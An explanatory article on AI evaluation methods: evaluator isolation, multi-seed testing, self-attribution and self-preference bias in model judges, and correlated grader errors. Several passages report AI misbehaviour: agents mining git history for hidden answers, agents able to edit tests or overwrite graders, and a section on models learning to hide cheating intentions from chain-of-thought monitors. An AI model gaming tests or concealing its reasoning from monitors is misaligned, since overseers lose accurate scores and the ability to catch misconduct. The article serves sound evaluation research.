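# Evaluator isolation and multi-seed testing in AI evaluation

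## What an evaluation score measures and how it can mislead

AI evaluations are tests that developers, governments and outside researchers use to score the behaviour of an AI system. Evaluator isolation and multi-seed testing guard against two ways these scores can mislead. Evaluator isolation keeps the grader separate from the system it grades, because a grader that favours its own work, or that the system can tamper with, tends to push the score the same way in every run. Multi-seed testing repeats the evaluation with different random choices, because the score from a single run depends partly on luck and can make a system look better than it is.

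### The parts of an evaluation

An evaluation starts from a set of tasks. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a task as a single test with specified inputs and success criteria. The system under test is the model or agent being evaluated. An agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools such as a browser or a command line. The harness is the software that hands over the tasks, runs the system and records the score. The evaluator is whatever decides that score.

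GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of 198 multiple-choice science questions, has all of these parts in a simple form. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently of the developers, describes how the harness puts each question and its four possible answers into a template and sends the text to the model. A short pattern-matching program then finds the chosen letter in the reply and checks it against the answer key. The score is the percentage of correct answers.

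Anthropic distinguishes an agent's transcript, the full record of its attempt, from the outcome. For an agent that books flights, the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. An evaluator that reads only the transcript may see "Your flight has been booked" and pass an agent that booked nothing. The system under test also includes the scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions, which some developers call an "agent harness". Epoch AI reports that changing only the scaffold can change scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

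The evaluator can be a person, a language model or a test program. Human experts are slow and expensive, but developers use their judgements to check the other two. A model judge marks each answer against a written rubric. It can handle essays and conversations, where many different answers are acceptable, but it may give the same answer different marks on different occasions. A test program looks for an exact match, or runs the code that the system wrote to see whether it works. It costs little to run and always gives the same answer the same verdict, but that verdict can be wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark. A researcher at Anthropic then found several faults in the test, including a grading rule that rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…", an error that repeated runs would not have corrected. With the test repaired and a less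 restrictive scaffold, the model scored 95%.

### Bias and random error

A simple sum separates the two ways in which a score can go wrong:

$$\text{score} = \text{true performance} + \text{bias} + \text{random error}$$

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two definitions of a model's true performance. Benchmark accuracy is how well the model does on the questions in the benchmark. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do across the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is harder to estimate because a different and equally good set of questions would have given a somewhat different score. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy even when the evidence is too weak to show that they differ in generalized accuracy.

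Bias is the part of the error that stays the same when the measurement is repeated. *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement from Stanford AIMS Lab, gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high. Random error is the part that changes unpredictably between repeats, and its average is generally assumed to be zero, according to the official vocabulary of measurement science from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM). Random error can be large enough to hide the differences that people care about. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and settings with OpenAI's gpt-oss model on GPQA-Diamond, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. With only 198 questions, that spread was not statistically significant, and scores varied within a similar range even when the implementation stayed the same.

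Averaging repeated runs shrinks the random error but not the bias, which is the same in every run. Suppose each of n runs has an independent random error with standard deviation σ. The variances (squared standard deviations) of independent errors add, so the sum of the n errors has variance nσ². Dividing the sum by n to get the average divides the variance by n², so the average error has variance σ²/n and standard deviation σ/√n.

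*AgentLens* (2026), an evaluation of coding agents, ran one configuration of the model GLM-5.1 five times and got a mean of 67.28 on a 100-point scale, with a standard deviation of 0.94. Dividing by the square root of the number of runs gives a standard deviation of about 0.42 for an average of five runs and 0.21 for an average of twenty. Suppose the evaluator had scored every run three points too high. Both averages would also be three points too high, and the additional runs would only make the wrong score look more certain.

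Some definitions hide this problem. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on methods that improve an agent's prompts, skills or memory over time, defines the true quality of the result as its expected score over repeated evaluations, so any constant bias counts as quality. This does little harm when the bias applies equally to two versions being compared, because subtracting one score from the other removes it. The harm is serious when the evaluator favours one version, which is the risk when the evaluator shares something with only one of them.

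The square-root rule also requires the runs to be independent. Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tasks by examining the git history, a log of code changes, left by previous trials. Because later runs drew on earlier ones, counting them as separate evidence would overstate what the evaluation had shown. Failures can also be linked, for example when several trials run out of memory on the same machine. Anthropic recommends starting each trial from a clean environment.

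Both safeguards have much older forms. Medical trials use blind assessment, in which the person who judges whether a patient has improved does not know which treatment the patient received. Repeated measurement is common in the physical sciences. The guide to measurement uncertainty from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) describes results based on repeated observations under the same conditions, and attributes the variation between observations to influences that cannot be held completely constant.

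### Evaluator isolation and shared context

Evaluator isolation means giving the evaluator only the information about the system under test that is necessary for a verdict, and preventing the system from accessing the evaluator. For example, a judge marking an essay needs the question, the essay and the rubric, but not the identity of the model that wrote the essay. That model should have no way to change the mark. Shared context is anything the evaluator and the system have in common that can influence the verdict, such as a conversation, a model or a computing environment.

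When someone asks a chatbot to write a cover letter and then, in the same chat, to mark it out of ten, the model's input includes the earlier turn that presents the letter as its own work. The mark may therefore reflect self-attribution bias, a model's tendency to rate the same work more favourably when the conversation presents it as the model's own. Pasting the letter into a new chat without saying who wrote it removes that cue and leaves the text unchanged.

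Starting a new chat does not remove the bias that can arise when the judge and the system being judged use the same model. Suppose a shop is choosing between two customer-service chatbots and asks the model behind one of them to pick the better replies. Even with the names removed, the judge may prefer the replies that came from its own model, a tendency known as self-preference. The same concern applies to closely related models, such as two versions from the same developer or a model trained on the other's answers. Adding more judges helps only if their biases differ. *CyclicJudge* (2026), a paper on assigning several model judges to a benchmark, measures each judge's bias relative to the whole panel of available judges. Rotating the judges evenly cancels those differences, but a preference that the entire panel shares remains in the average. High agreement between judges does not rule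 out bias either, as Stanford AIMS Lab points out, since two judges can agree because they have the same bias.

The third kind of shared context is the computer. A programmer asks a coding agent to make a failing test pass, and the agent has permission to edit the test file. The agent can repair the program or change the test. It may also come across hidden data, such as expected answers or unreleased test inputs, that it should not see. NIST describes agents on SWE-bench Verified that searched a project's git history and found information about later versions of the code they were supposed to fix. For measurement purposes, NIST counts such a solution as cheating if it violates the intent of the people who set the test, even if the agent broke no explicit rule. That seems right, because the score misstates the agent's ability either way.

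A safeguard against one form of influence may not prevent others. A judge from a different developer, working in a new conversation, shares neither the chat nor the model with the system under test, but an agent could still alter the file that stores the verdict. Using a test program avoids a model's bias toward its own writing, but an agent with the right permissions can overwrite the program. Even a completely separate judge may favour longer answers or whichever answer it reads first. Stanford AIMS Lab recommends swapping the order of the answers to expose the second bias, since a judge that always prefers the first answer will pick a different one after the swap.

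### What a random seed controls

Software usually produces "random" numbers by applying a fixed procedure to a starting number, called the random seed. The same seed in the same program gives the same sequence of numbers. Researchers keep the seed fixed to repeat an experiment, and change it to find out how far the result depended on chance. In some automated auditing tools, such as the open-source Petri, a "seed" is instead a written instruction from which the tool builds a test conversation. Trying fifty of those seeds means testing fifty scenarios rather than running one scenario fifty times.

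A training seed sets the random choices made in training a model, such as the initial values of its weights and the order in which it sees its training data. Training with the same recipe but a different seed produces a different model, which can get a different score. Retraining several times with different seeds and averaging the scores reduces the error that comes from this randomness. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026), a paper on the variance of machine-learning benchmarks, points out that if every retrained model is tested on the same examples, the error from the choice of those examples remains. Retraining has no benefit if the training procedure has no randomness.

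A sampling seed affects the answers a trained model gives. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, or piece of a word, and the software draws one, so the same question can get different answers. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) treats this seed as separate from the choice of question, so evaluators can average several answers to each question and measure how much they vary. A setting called temperature controls how readily the software draws less likely words. At zero it should always take the most likely word, but in practice the output still varies. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of governments called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, attributes this to causes such as the way a provider groups requests into batches, and recommends several trials for each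 test item. Epoch AI notes that not all providers let users set the seed. With those that don't, "multi-seed" testing means repeating the evaluation without control over the seed.

The task environment can also have a seed, which might determine the layout of a game level, the stock in a simulated shop or the order in which customers arrive. Some environments contain another language model, such as the one that plays the customer in tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents. That model's replies can vary from run to run, so an agent may fail because the simulated customer was more confusing than in the previous run.

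Finally, a model judge also draws its words from probabilities, so it may mark the same answer differently on a second reading. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises paying particular attention to such graders. Researchers can measure this effect by having the judge mark one saved set of answers repeatedly. Generating new answers each time would mix the judge's variation with the system's. *AgentLens* found that the judge was the smaller source of variation across its five runs. It traced 60.5% of the variance in the overall score to formal verification, which checks whether the agent reached the required final state. Of 32 test points, 15 passed that check in every run, one failed in every run and 16 gave mixed results.

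Changing one seed shows only the variation that seed controls. A developer who runs one trained model a hundred times learns about that model, but not about how the next model from the same recipe would do. *The Resolution Hypothesis* makes the same distinction for methods that improve agents, where the method may produce a better or worse agent each time and each agent's score also varies between tests. It finds that researchers in that field often report one agent from one run of the method and test it once, so they can't separate the two sources of variation.

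## Grading work in the conversation that produced it

Coding agents often review their own changes before a developer accepts them. Requesting the review in the conversation where the agent wrote the code is easiest, because the files and instructions are already there, but it invites self-attribution bias. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) measured this bias by placing the same work in different parts of a conversation.

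### Three ways to present the same work

A chat model's input is a transcript divided into user turns, which contain what a person or software acting for one sends, and assistant turns, which contain the model's replies. In the baseline condition, Khullar and colleagues started a new conversation with a user turn containing the work and a request to rate it, normally without naming an author. In the same-turn condition, the model produced the work and rated it in a single reply. In the previous-turn condition, the work appeared in an earlier assistant turn, and the user then asked for a rating.

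Software can also paste text into an assistant turn, so that it appears as the model's earlier reply even if a person or another model wrote it. This let the researchers vary where the work appeared independently of who wrote it. They call a rating on-policy when the model judges work it has just generated, and off-policy when it judges a fixed example from elsewhere.

The models came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The paper counts ten but names eleven, the newest of which are from August 2025.

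In the code-correctness experiment, the models wrote patches (sets of code changes) for bugs from SWE-bench. Khullar and colleagues picked bugs that a weaker model, LLaMA-70B, had failed to fix, so plausible but wrong patches would be common. Each model had one attempt per bug, and the benchmark's tests determined whether the patch worked. The model also rated the patch on a ten-point scale, where the top marks meant it should pass every test.

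The question is then how well the ratings separate the patches that passed from the ones that failed. The usual measure is the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". Pick one passing patch and one failing patch at random. The AUROC is the probability that the passing patch has the higher rating, with a tie counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(r_{\text{pass}} > r_{\text{fail}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(r_{\text{pass}} = r_{\text{fail}})$$

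A grader that guesses has an AUROC of 0.5, and one that always rates passing patches above failing ones has an AUROC of 1. Khullar and colleagues report 0.99 at baseline, 0.92 when the patch was in a previous turn, and 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the patch in one reply. The ratings therefore put about 1, 8 and 11 pairs in 100 in the wrong order, respectively.

This happened because ratings of failing patches rose more than ratings of passing ones. Suppose failing patches average 4 and passing patches average 9 in a new conversation, but the averages are 7 and 9 in the original conversation. Individual ratings vary around those averages, so more failing patches would outscore passing ones in the original conversation. Adding one point to every rating would not have had this effect, because the AUROC depends only on the order of the ratings. For the same reason, a developer can't fix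 the problem by subtracting a fixed number of points from every self-review.

Khullar and colleagues describe the 0.99 figure in one place as the baseline for on-policy patches and in another as the result for off-policy ones. According to a caption, GPT-5 rated its own code in the on-policy case, while Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's code in the off-policy case. Part of the drop from 0.99 to 0.89 may therefore come from the change of rater. Their cross-model comparison is safer evidence on this point because it compares each model's ratings with that model's own baseline. The inflation was largest when models rated their own patches, and it often disappeared when they rated another model's.

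Ratings also tended to become more lenient in the paper's risk-monitoring scenarios, where models judged insecure code or risky actions taken with email and computer tools.

### Telling a model that it wrote the work

The obvious explanation is that models grade work more leniently when they believe it is theirs. If so, telling a model "you wrote this" should be enough to raise its ratings. Khullar and colleagues call this explicit attribution. In implicit attribution, only the structure of the conversation indicates who wrote the work.

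One experiment tested whether telling a model who wrote an insecure patch changed how harmful the model rated it. Each patch appeared in a user turn of a new conversation, with a prompt that said the model had written it, said another model had written it, or didn't mention the author. A given model's average ratings under the three prompts were typically within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. When the model instead rated a patch it had generated earlier in the same conversation, it judged the patch much less harmful.

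Khullar and colleagues leave the mechanism to future work, but their results narrow it down. The model treats a patch in the user turn as something to inspect, and labelling the patch as its own hardly changes that. Position can't be the whole explanation, since another model's patch often gets no bonus when it appears in the assistant turn. The effect is strongest when the patch is in the assistant turn and the model wrote it, which suggests that the model in some way recognises its own answer. The researchers compare this to commitment in people, who tend to defend a choice because they have made it, but the experiments did not test this analogy.

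For a developer, this means that removing "your patch" from a review prompt does little if the rest of the conversation stays. Starting a new conversation helps even if the prompt mentions who wrote the patch.

Many current models write out hidden reasoning before they answer, and developers can limit how much. Khullar and colleagues varied this limit for Claude Sonnet 4 as it rated insecure code, and found no consistent reduction in the bias. This is unsurprising if the conversation causes the bias, because the conversation is still in the model's input while it reasons. In some cases the bias did weaken with longer reasoning, and the researchers suggest this is because the added text makes the situation less like judging something the model has only just written. The test covered one model and one task, which is too little to conclude that no amount of reasoning helps any model.

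### Why tests on fixed examples overrate a self-grader

Before relying on a model to review its own code, a careful developer would test it as a reviewer. The natural way is to collect a few hundred patches with known results, insert them into the conversation as the model's earlier work, and compare the model's ratings with the results. The developer can reuse the same patches for every new model.

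In the code-correctness experiment, testing the grader on a fixed collection of patches gave an AUROC of 0.99 in both the same-turn and previous-turn formats. For a model's own new patches, the figures were 0.89 and 0.92. A developer who had seen only the first result would expect the grader to almost never confuse good and bad patches, and might set the pass mark too low. The fixed collection contains little of the grader's own work, which is the kind it grades least accurately.

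Taken alone, a test on fixed examples can even suggest the opposite, that self-review makes models more critical. In one of the paper's simpler tasks, ten models rated the harmfulness of fixed answers to ethical questions. Three were more lenient when the conversation presented the answer as their own, and the other seven were stricter. Gemma 3 27B was stricter by 2.42 points on average.

The remedy is to test a grader on work it has just produced, in the same format it will use for actual grading. This takes more effort because someone has to establish the correct verdict for each new piece of work. For code with good tests, the extra effort is small. For essays or research reports, it may mean paying experts every time the model changes, so starting a new conversation for each grade may be cheaper.

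The size of the effect in ordinary use remains unclear. Khullar and colleagues used short, simple interactions and did not study agents that work for many turns or software that condenses a long history into a summary. They also point out that some of their tests may understate the bias. For example, a model that had not also been asked for a rating wrote the patches in the same-turn condition, and the text omitted the reasoning behind them.

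### The self-correction blind spot

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) tested whether models correct their own mistakes as readily as other people's. Tsui inserted the same error, such as "1 + 1 = 3", either in the user's message for the model to answer or at the start of the model's own reply for it to continue.

Tsui defines the self-correction blind spot as

$$1 - \frac{P(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{error in the model's reply})}{P(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{error in the user's message})}$$

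If a model recovers from 80% of the errors in user messages but only 28% of the same errors in its own replies, its blind spot is 1 − 28/80, or 65%. The average was 64.5% across 14 open-source non-reasoning models, meaning models not trained to think at length before answering. Claude Sonnet 4's blind spot was 41.4%.

The models could correct the errors when a user made them, so lack of knowledge does not explain the difference. Tsui attributes it mainly to training data. In the usual collections of example conversations, the median example contains no correction phrase such as "wait" or "hold on", while collections generated by reasoning models contain dozens per example. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% without further training.

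Tsui's experiment is weaker evidence about grading than it first appears, because nobody asks the model to check its own reply. The model just continues writing, whereas a wrong statement in a user's message invites a response. Part of the 64.5% may come from that difference. The difference may also explain why the word "Wait" had a large effect here, while a larger reasoning budget had little effect on Khullar and colleagues' graders. "Wait" triggers a check that would not otherwise have happened, but those graders had already been told to check.

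Tsui also tested errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected. When the same errors appeared in a user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The rest may have been beyond the models' knowledge, or the models may have failed to use what they knew. A developer who moves reviews into new conversations should therefore expect the model to miss most of the mistakes it didn't know how to avoid.

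### Cross-Context Review

In Cross-Context Review, a model reviews work in a new session, with no access to the conversation that produced it. The experiment that introduced the method in March 2026 used 30 artifacts (pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts) containing 150 planted errors. One error made a calculator count Saturdays as business days, and another credited a software protocol to the wrong company. Claude Opus 4.6 produced the artifacts and reviewed them under four conditions, in three runs.

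The measure was F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the reviewer's findings that match a planted error, and recall is the share of planted errors that the reviewer finds:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose an artifact has five planted errors and a reviewer reports ten problems, two of which match planted errors. Precision is 20%, recall is 40% and F1 is about 27%. A reviewer can't get a high F1 by flagging everything, which gives low precision, or by reporting only the most obvious mistake, which gives low recall.

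| Where the review took place | What the reviewer had | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| New session | The artifact and review instructions | 28.6% |
| Original session, one review | The artifact and the conversation behind it | 27.1% |
| Separate reviewing agent | The artifact and the prompt that led to it | 23.8% |
| Original session, second review | The artifact, the conversation and the first review | 21.7% |

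These figures come from a revised analysis. The first version reported that the new session beat all three alternatives, but it tested statistical significance on the first run only. The revision averages the runs and leaves out one run of the single review in the original session because its records could not be verified. The new session still clearly beats a second review in the original session (p = 0.004 after correction for multiple comparisons). The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two conditions were equally good. The new session's lead over the reviewer with the original prompt is no longer significant (p = 0.057), nor is its lead over a single review in the original session (p = 0.26).

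The last comparison is the relevant one for most people deciding where to ask for a review, and it shows no clear benefit from a new session. The experiment supports the narrower claim that a second review is better done in a new session than in the same session as the first. Asking again in the same session seems to have produced more false alarms, as precision was 26.2% after one review and 21.0% after the second.

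Even the narrower result has a confound. The artifacts were in Korean, and the model reviewed them in Korean in the original session but in English in the other two conditions. Claude may be a better reviewer in English, but the program that matched findings to planted errors looked for Korean keywords, so it may have missed correct findings written in English. It is hard to know which effect was larger. The records also lack the model's raw output, so an outsider would have difficulty checking what each session contained. This matters because "the same session" only means that the software included the earlier conversation in the model's input.

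Detection was poor in every condition. F1 always lies between precision and recall, so even in the best condition at least one of them was below 29%. The cause may be the model, the matching program or the difficulty of the errors. Planted errors may also differ from those a model makes naturally, which Tsui's evidence suggests are much harder for it to detect.

A follow-up, *More Rounds, More Noise* (2026), tested whether several rounds of review improve on one review in a new session. One multi-round version did about one standard deviation worse, but it had only one run, while the others had three. The follow-up again used Claude Opus 4.6 and planted errors, so it is not an independent replication.

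Khullar and colleagues provide the better evidence for starting a new conversation, because they tested several models and could check the ratings of code against test results. Cross-Context Review tested something closer to everyday practice, where a reviewer has to find the problems as well as assign a mark. In that test, the advantage of a new conversation over a single same-session review was too small to distinguish from chance.

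### What a fresh evaluator should see

To apply the method, a user exports the finished work without the rest of the conversation, writes down the task and the marking criteria, and gives all three to a model in a new session. The prompt may need very little. Khullar and colleagues' baseline prompt contained the description of the bug, the proposed patch, a rubric explaining the ten-point scale and a request for a rating with a short explanation.

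Reviewing the work in a new session also costs little. A review in the Cross-Context Review experiment took about 5,000 tokens (pieces of words), while a typical session producing the work takes more than 50,000. Asking a follow-up question in the old session can also save money, because the software may have stored its processing of the earlier text, but Khullar and colleagues warn that doing so probably reduces accuracy.

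The main objection is that the conversation history contains information the evaluator needs. Suppose a developer asks an agent to modernise the dates in an accounting program. Halfway through, the developer mentions that one report must keep the old format because the tax office's software can't read the new one. The agent follows the instruction. An evaluator that sees only the original request and the finished code will mark the old format as a mistake.

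Moving the exception into the specification solves this problem. The evaluator should receive everything that determines whether the work is right, including requirements that came up late in the conversation. Copying these from the user's messages is better than having the agent summarise them. An agent that misunderstood the task might describe what it did instead of what the user wanted, and the evaluator would then compare the work with the misunderstanding.

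The evaluator also needs the surrounding files and a way to run the tests if it is checking code, or the sources if it is checking a research report. The draft paper on Cross-Context Review shows the danger of leaving these out. A review in a new session found 15 errors in the draft but missed the problems in its bibliography. A later session focused on the references found that seven of the 15 entries had wrong or invented author names. A model can read a plausible but wrong name many times without noticing the error unless it looks up the publication.

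The evaluator should not receive the agent's arguments for its own work. If the agent says it tested the program thoroughly and found no problem with leap years, the evaluator should still test a leap year. Earlier marks and the agent's confidence in its answer should also be withheld, since a second opinion is worth less if the evaluator already knows the first. Withholding the author's identity reduces self-attribution bias less than grading in a new conversation does, but it takes no extra effort and may reduce other biases, such as self-preference.

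It is less clear whether the reviewer should see the original prompt. In the Cross-Context Review experiment, the reviewer with the prompt scored lower than the one without it, but the difference was not quite significant. The planted errors also favoured the reviewer without the prompt, since a mistake such as treating Saturday as a business day can be spotted without knowing what the user asked for. The prompt matters when the work is internally correct but does the wrong thing, for example when an agent writes an excellent summary of the wrong document. A reasonable compromise is to give the reviewer the requirements from the prompt and leave out the rest of the discussion.

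Sometimes an evaluator has to judge the conversation itself. The final state of a folder, for example, doesn't show whether the user gave an agent permission to delete files. In such cases, the evaluator should get the full transcript as a document in a user turn of a new conversation. It then has all the same information, but reads the agent's actions as material to assess rather than as its own previous replies, as the agent would. Khullar and colleagues suggest the same approach and describe the failures they found as relatively easy to avoid this way.

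### Hiding a model's reasoning from its graders

A model's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before its answer, is a difficult case. It might contain evidence an evaluator needs, such as a plan to cheat, but also a persuasive argument for a wrong answer.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, sets out early guidelines for the evidence a developer should have before continuing to train an advanced model by reinforcement learning. During this training, graders score the model's attempts, and the process makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, under the guidelines, automated graders should not be able to see the model's step-by-step reasoning.

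This resembles evaluator isolation, but it is meant to stop models from learning to evade the separate monitors that read their reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. If a grader takes points away whenever a model writes that it intends to cheat, the model can avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by cheating without writing the intention down. Training may reward either one. As OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains, a model that states its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that leaves it out, so developers have good reason to avoid teaching models to leave it out.

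OpenAI accidentally broke this rule when an error exposed the chain of thought to graders during some of the training of its recent models. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis, which included evidence that the error had not made the models harder to monitor. Limited exposure may therefore do little damage, but that doesn't justify doing it deliberately.

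The reason for hiding the chain of thought applies much less to an evaluation whose scores play no part in training. The evaluator can then decide whether to read the reasoning based on what it is judging. It can run a patch to see whether it works and ignore the reasoning, but the reasoning may be the best available evidence of whether a model found an answer honestly or copied it from a leaked key. The reason for hiding it still applies if a developer repeatedly uses the scores to choose between versions of a model, because this also favours models that hide their intentions, even though the scores never enter the training directly.

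It can also be useful to question the model in its original conversation. OpenAI's *evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that asking a model follow-up questions, and having a monitor read the reasoning behind its replies, makes its behaviour easier to predict. This is compatible with the results on self-attribution bias, because the model only answers questions about its work and the monitor makes the judgement. An evaluation can therefore use the model's answers as evidence, as long as a separate evaluator decides how much weight to give them.

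## Grading by the same model or a close relative

A judge in a new conversation may still be the same model as the author, with the same preferences and gaps in knowledge. Suppose a model has learned the wrong dose for a medicine and writes it in a patient leaflet. A fresh copy might approve the leaflet because it favours text written the way it writes, which is called self-preference. It might also approve it because it has learned the same wrong dose, in which case it would approve anyone's leaflet with that dose. This second problem is a correlated error, meaning that the judge and the author tend to go wrong on the same items. Rewriting the leaflet in another style might remove the self-preference, but the judge would still miss the wrong dose.

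### From self-preference to family bias

Much of the early evidence on self-preference comes from *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery et al., 2024). The paper used summaries of news articles and tested models that are now long out of date, such as GPT-4. Models that were better at recognising their own summaries also tended to favour them more.

In the same year, Wataoka and colleagues offered the simpler explanation that judges favour text they find easy to predict. A model writes by choosing words it gives a high probability, so its own text is easy for it to predict whether or not it recognises the text as its own. If this is the cause, judges should also favour text from related models that write similarly.

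*Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou et al., 2025) tested for both kinds of bias while adjusting for answer quality. It found self-preference in GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and almost none in two weaker Claude models, while Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. Llama and Mistral judges did not favour their own families.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows that family bias is easy to mismeasure. A judge from each of four model families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) compared every pairing of the families' answers to 194 prompts, but no judge rated its own answers. A win counted as 1 and a tie as 0.5.

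Awuni and colleagues compared the average score each judge gave its own family's answers with the average the other three judges gave the same answers. All four judges favoured their own family, by between 3.4 points (Llama) and 8.4 points (Gemma). The Qwen and Yi judges both did so by 7.6 points. Qwen's answers got 0.620 from the Qwen judge and 0.544 from the others, while Yi's got 0.497 from the Yi judge and 0.421 from the others. Comparing a judge's scores for its own family with its scores for other families would confuse bias with answer quality, because Qwen's answers were the strongest of the four and Yi's were the weakest. That comparison would make the Qwen judge appear biased by 16 points (0.620 against 0.460) and the Yi judge appear fair (0.497 against 0.501).

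The 6.7-point average could matter in a close ranking. It is larger than eight of the nine gaps between adjacent models in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat model ranking that Awuni and colleagues used for comparison.

The data also fit the familiarity explanation. On average, judges gave each token in their own family's answers about twice the probability they gave tokens in other families' answers, and adjusting for this difference reduced the family effect by 61%. But familiarity may not cause the bias, because a shared way of organising an answer could raise both the probability and the rating. The models date from 2024, so the effect may be larger or smaller in current models.

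### How much self-preference remains after a fair comparison

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov et al., preprint, January 2026) argues that earlier studies confused self-preference with two other things. A judge may prefer its own answers because they are better, or it may vote for its own wrong answer because the question is so hard for it that it is close to guessing.

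They start by splitting the bias into two parts. Let a be the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer really is better, according to an answer key or a panel of unrelated judges. Let w be the average probability that the judge votes for its own answer when that answer is better, and u the same probability when it is worse. Then

$$\text{bias} = (1-a)\,u - a\,(1-w)$$

The first term is the share of all comparisons in which the judge votes for its own answer although the other is better, and the second is the share in which it votes for the other answer although its own is better. Suppose a judge's answer is better in 60 of 100 comparisons, and it votes for itself in 54 of those 60 and in 20 of the other 40. It has voted for itself 74 times instead of the correct 60, and the formula gives 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.14.

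A judge that guessed at random on hard questions would vote for its own worse answer half the time, so these unearned votes aren't necessarily favouritism. To get a baseline, Roytburg and colleagues take each question where the judge's answer lost to a reference answer, replace the judge's answer with another model's losing answer, and ask the judge to vote again. If the judge in the example voted for its own worse answers 50% of the time and for the replacements 45% of the time, only the difference of 5 percentage points would count as self-preference.

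They repeated four earlier sets of experiments with this baseline, using 37,448 evaluation pairs. Only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the baseline, and about half of the tests remained statistically significant. Results varied widely between models. On MATH-500, a set of maths problems, Llama 3.1 70B had voted for its own wrong answers 28.3% of the time, but it was slightly more likely to vote for another model's wrong answers. Qwen2.5-72B had voted for its own wrong answers 54.1% of the time, 20 points above the baseline, though on only 20 problems. Larger Qwen models also favoured themselves on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

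When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the news-summary experiment, the result reversed. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were 18 to 23 points less likely to vote for their own inferior summaries than for other models' inferior summaries. But GPT-5, a relative of both judges, decided which summaries were inferior. Human labels would make this result more convincing.

Awuni and colleagues had different judges grade the same answers, while Roytburg and colleagues had the same judge grade answers by different authors. Some bias remained with both methods. Self-preference therefore seems real in some models but smaller than the early measurements suggested, and a developer has to measure it for the judge they plan to use.

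The lower estimate is good news for someone ranking models, because a judge that is equally lenient with every model's mistakes distorts the order less. It doesn't help someone who needs to know whether an answer is right, since the Llama judge still voted for more than a quarter of its own wrong maths answers. Roytburg and colleagues got similar results when they limited the replacements to answers with the same mistake as the judge's own, which suggests that the mistake mattered more than who wrote the answer.

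### What a judge's approval is worth

The harm from correlated errors is easiest to see with invented numbers. A model produces 1,000 pieces of work, of which 700 are correct. The judge approves 95% of the correct pieces, which is 665. If it also approves 20% of the 300 wrong pieces, which is 60, then 665 of the 725 approved pieces are correct. Approval therefore raises the chance that a piece is correct from 70% to about 92%.

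Now suppose the judge shares many of the author's errors and approves 80% of the wrong work. It approves 240 wrong pieces as well as the 665 correct ones, and approval raises confidence only to about 73%. With f as the share of wrong work that the judge approves, the general formula for this example is

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{approved}) = \frac{0.70 \times 0.95}{0.70 \times 0.95 + 0.30 \times f}$$

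Shared errors also inflate the evaluation score. If the score is the percentage of work the judge approves and the true value is 70%, the score is 72.5% with the more independent judge and 90.5% with the judge that shares the model's errors.

Asking the same judge again may add nothing. Approval from three independent judges who each approve 20% of wrong work would raise confidence to 99.6%. If three copies of one judge approve exactly the same pieces, confidence stays at 92%. *Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026), a theoretical preprint that has not been peer reviewed, proves a general version of this. If all the judge's information about correctness comes through blind spots it shares with the author, any number of reviews provides no more information about correctness than those blind spots do.

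The same preprint argues that a new session with the same model makes errors less correlated, because it doesn't contain the reasoning that led to the mistake. This is plausible for mistakes the conversation caused, but the preprint relies on Tsui's planted errors, which the models were capable of correcting. The models missed most of their own errors, even when those errors appeared in a user's message.

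In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and measured "verifier gain", the share of approved answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. In the invented example, the gain is about 22 points for the more independent judge and 3.5 points for the other. Among the strongest models they tested, the gain was smallest when a model checked its own answers, larger when it checked answers from a related model, and largest when it checked answers from a different model family. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept a wrong answer from themselves or a related model.

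One harmless reason is that in 96% of their answers, Qwen3 models showed signs of checking their work while solving, so a second check by the same model had less left to find. The researchers also counted a base model and its further-trained version as different families, so their "cross-family" results include some close relatives.

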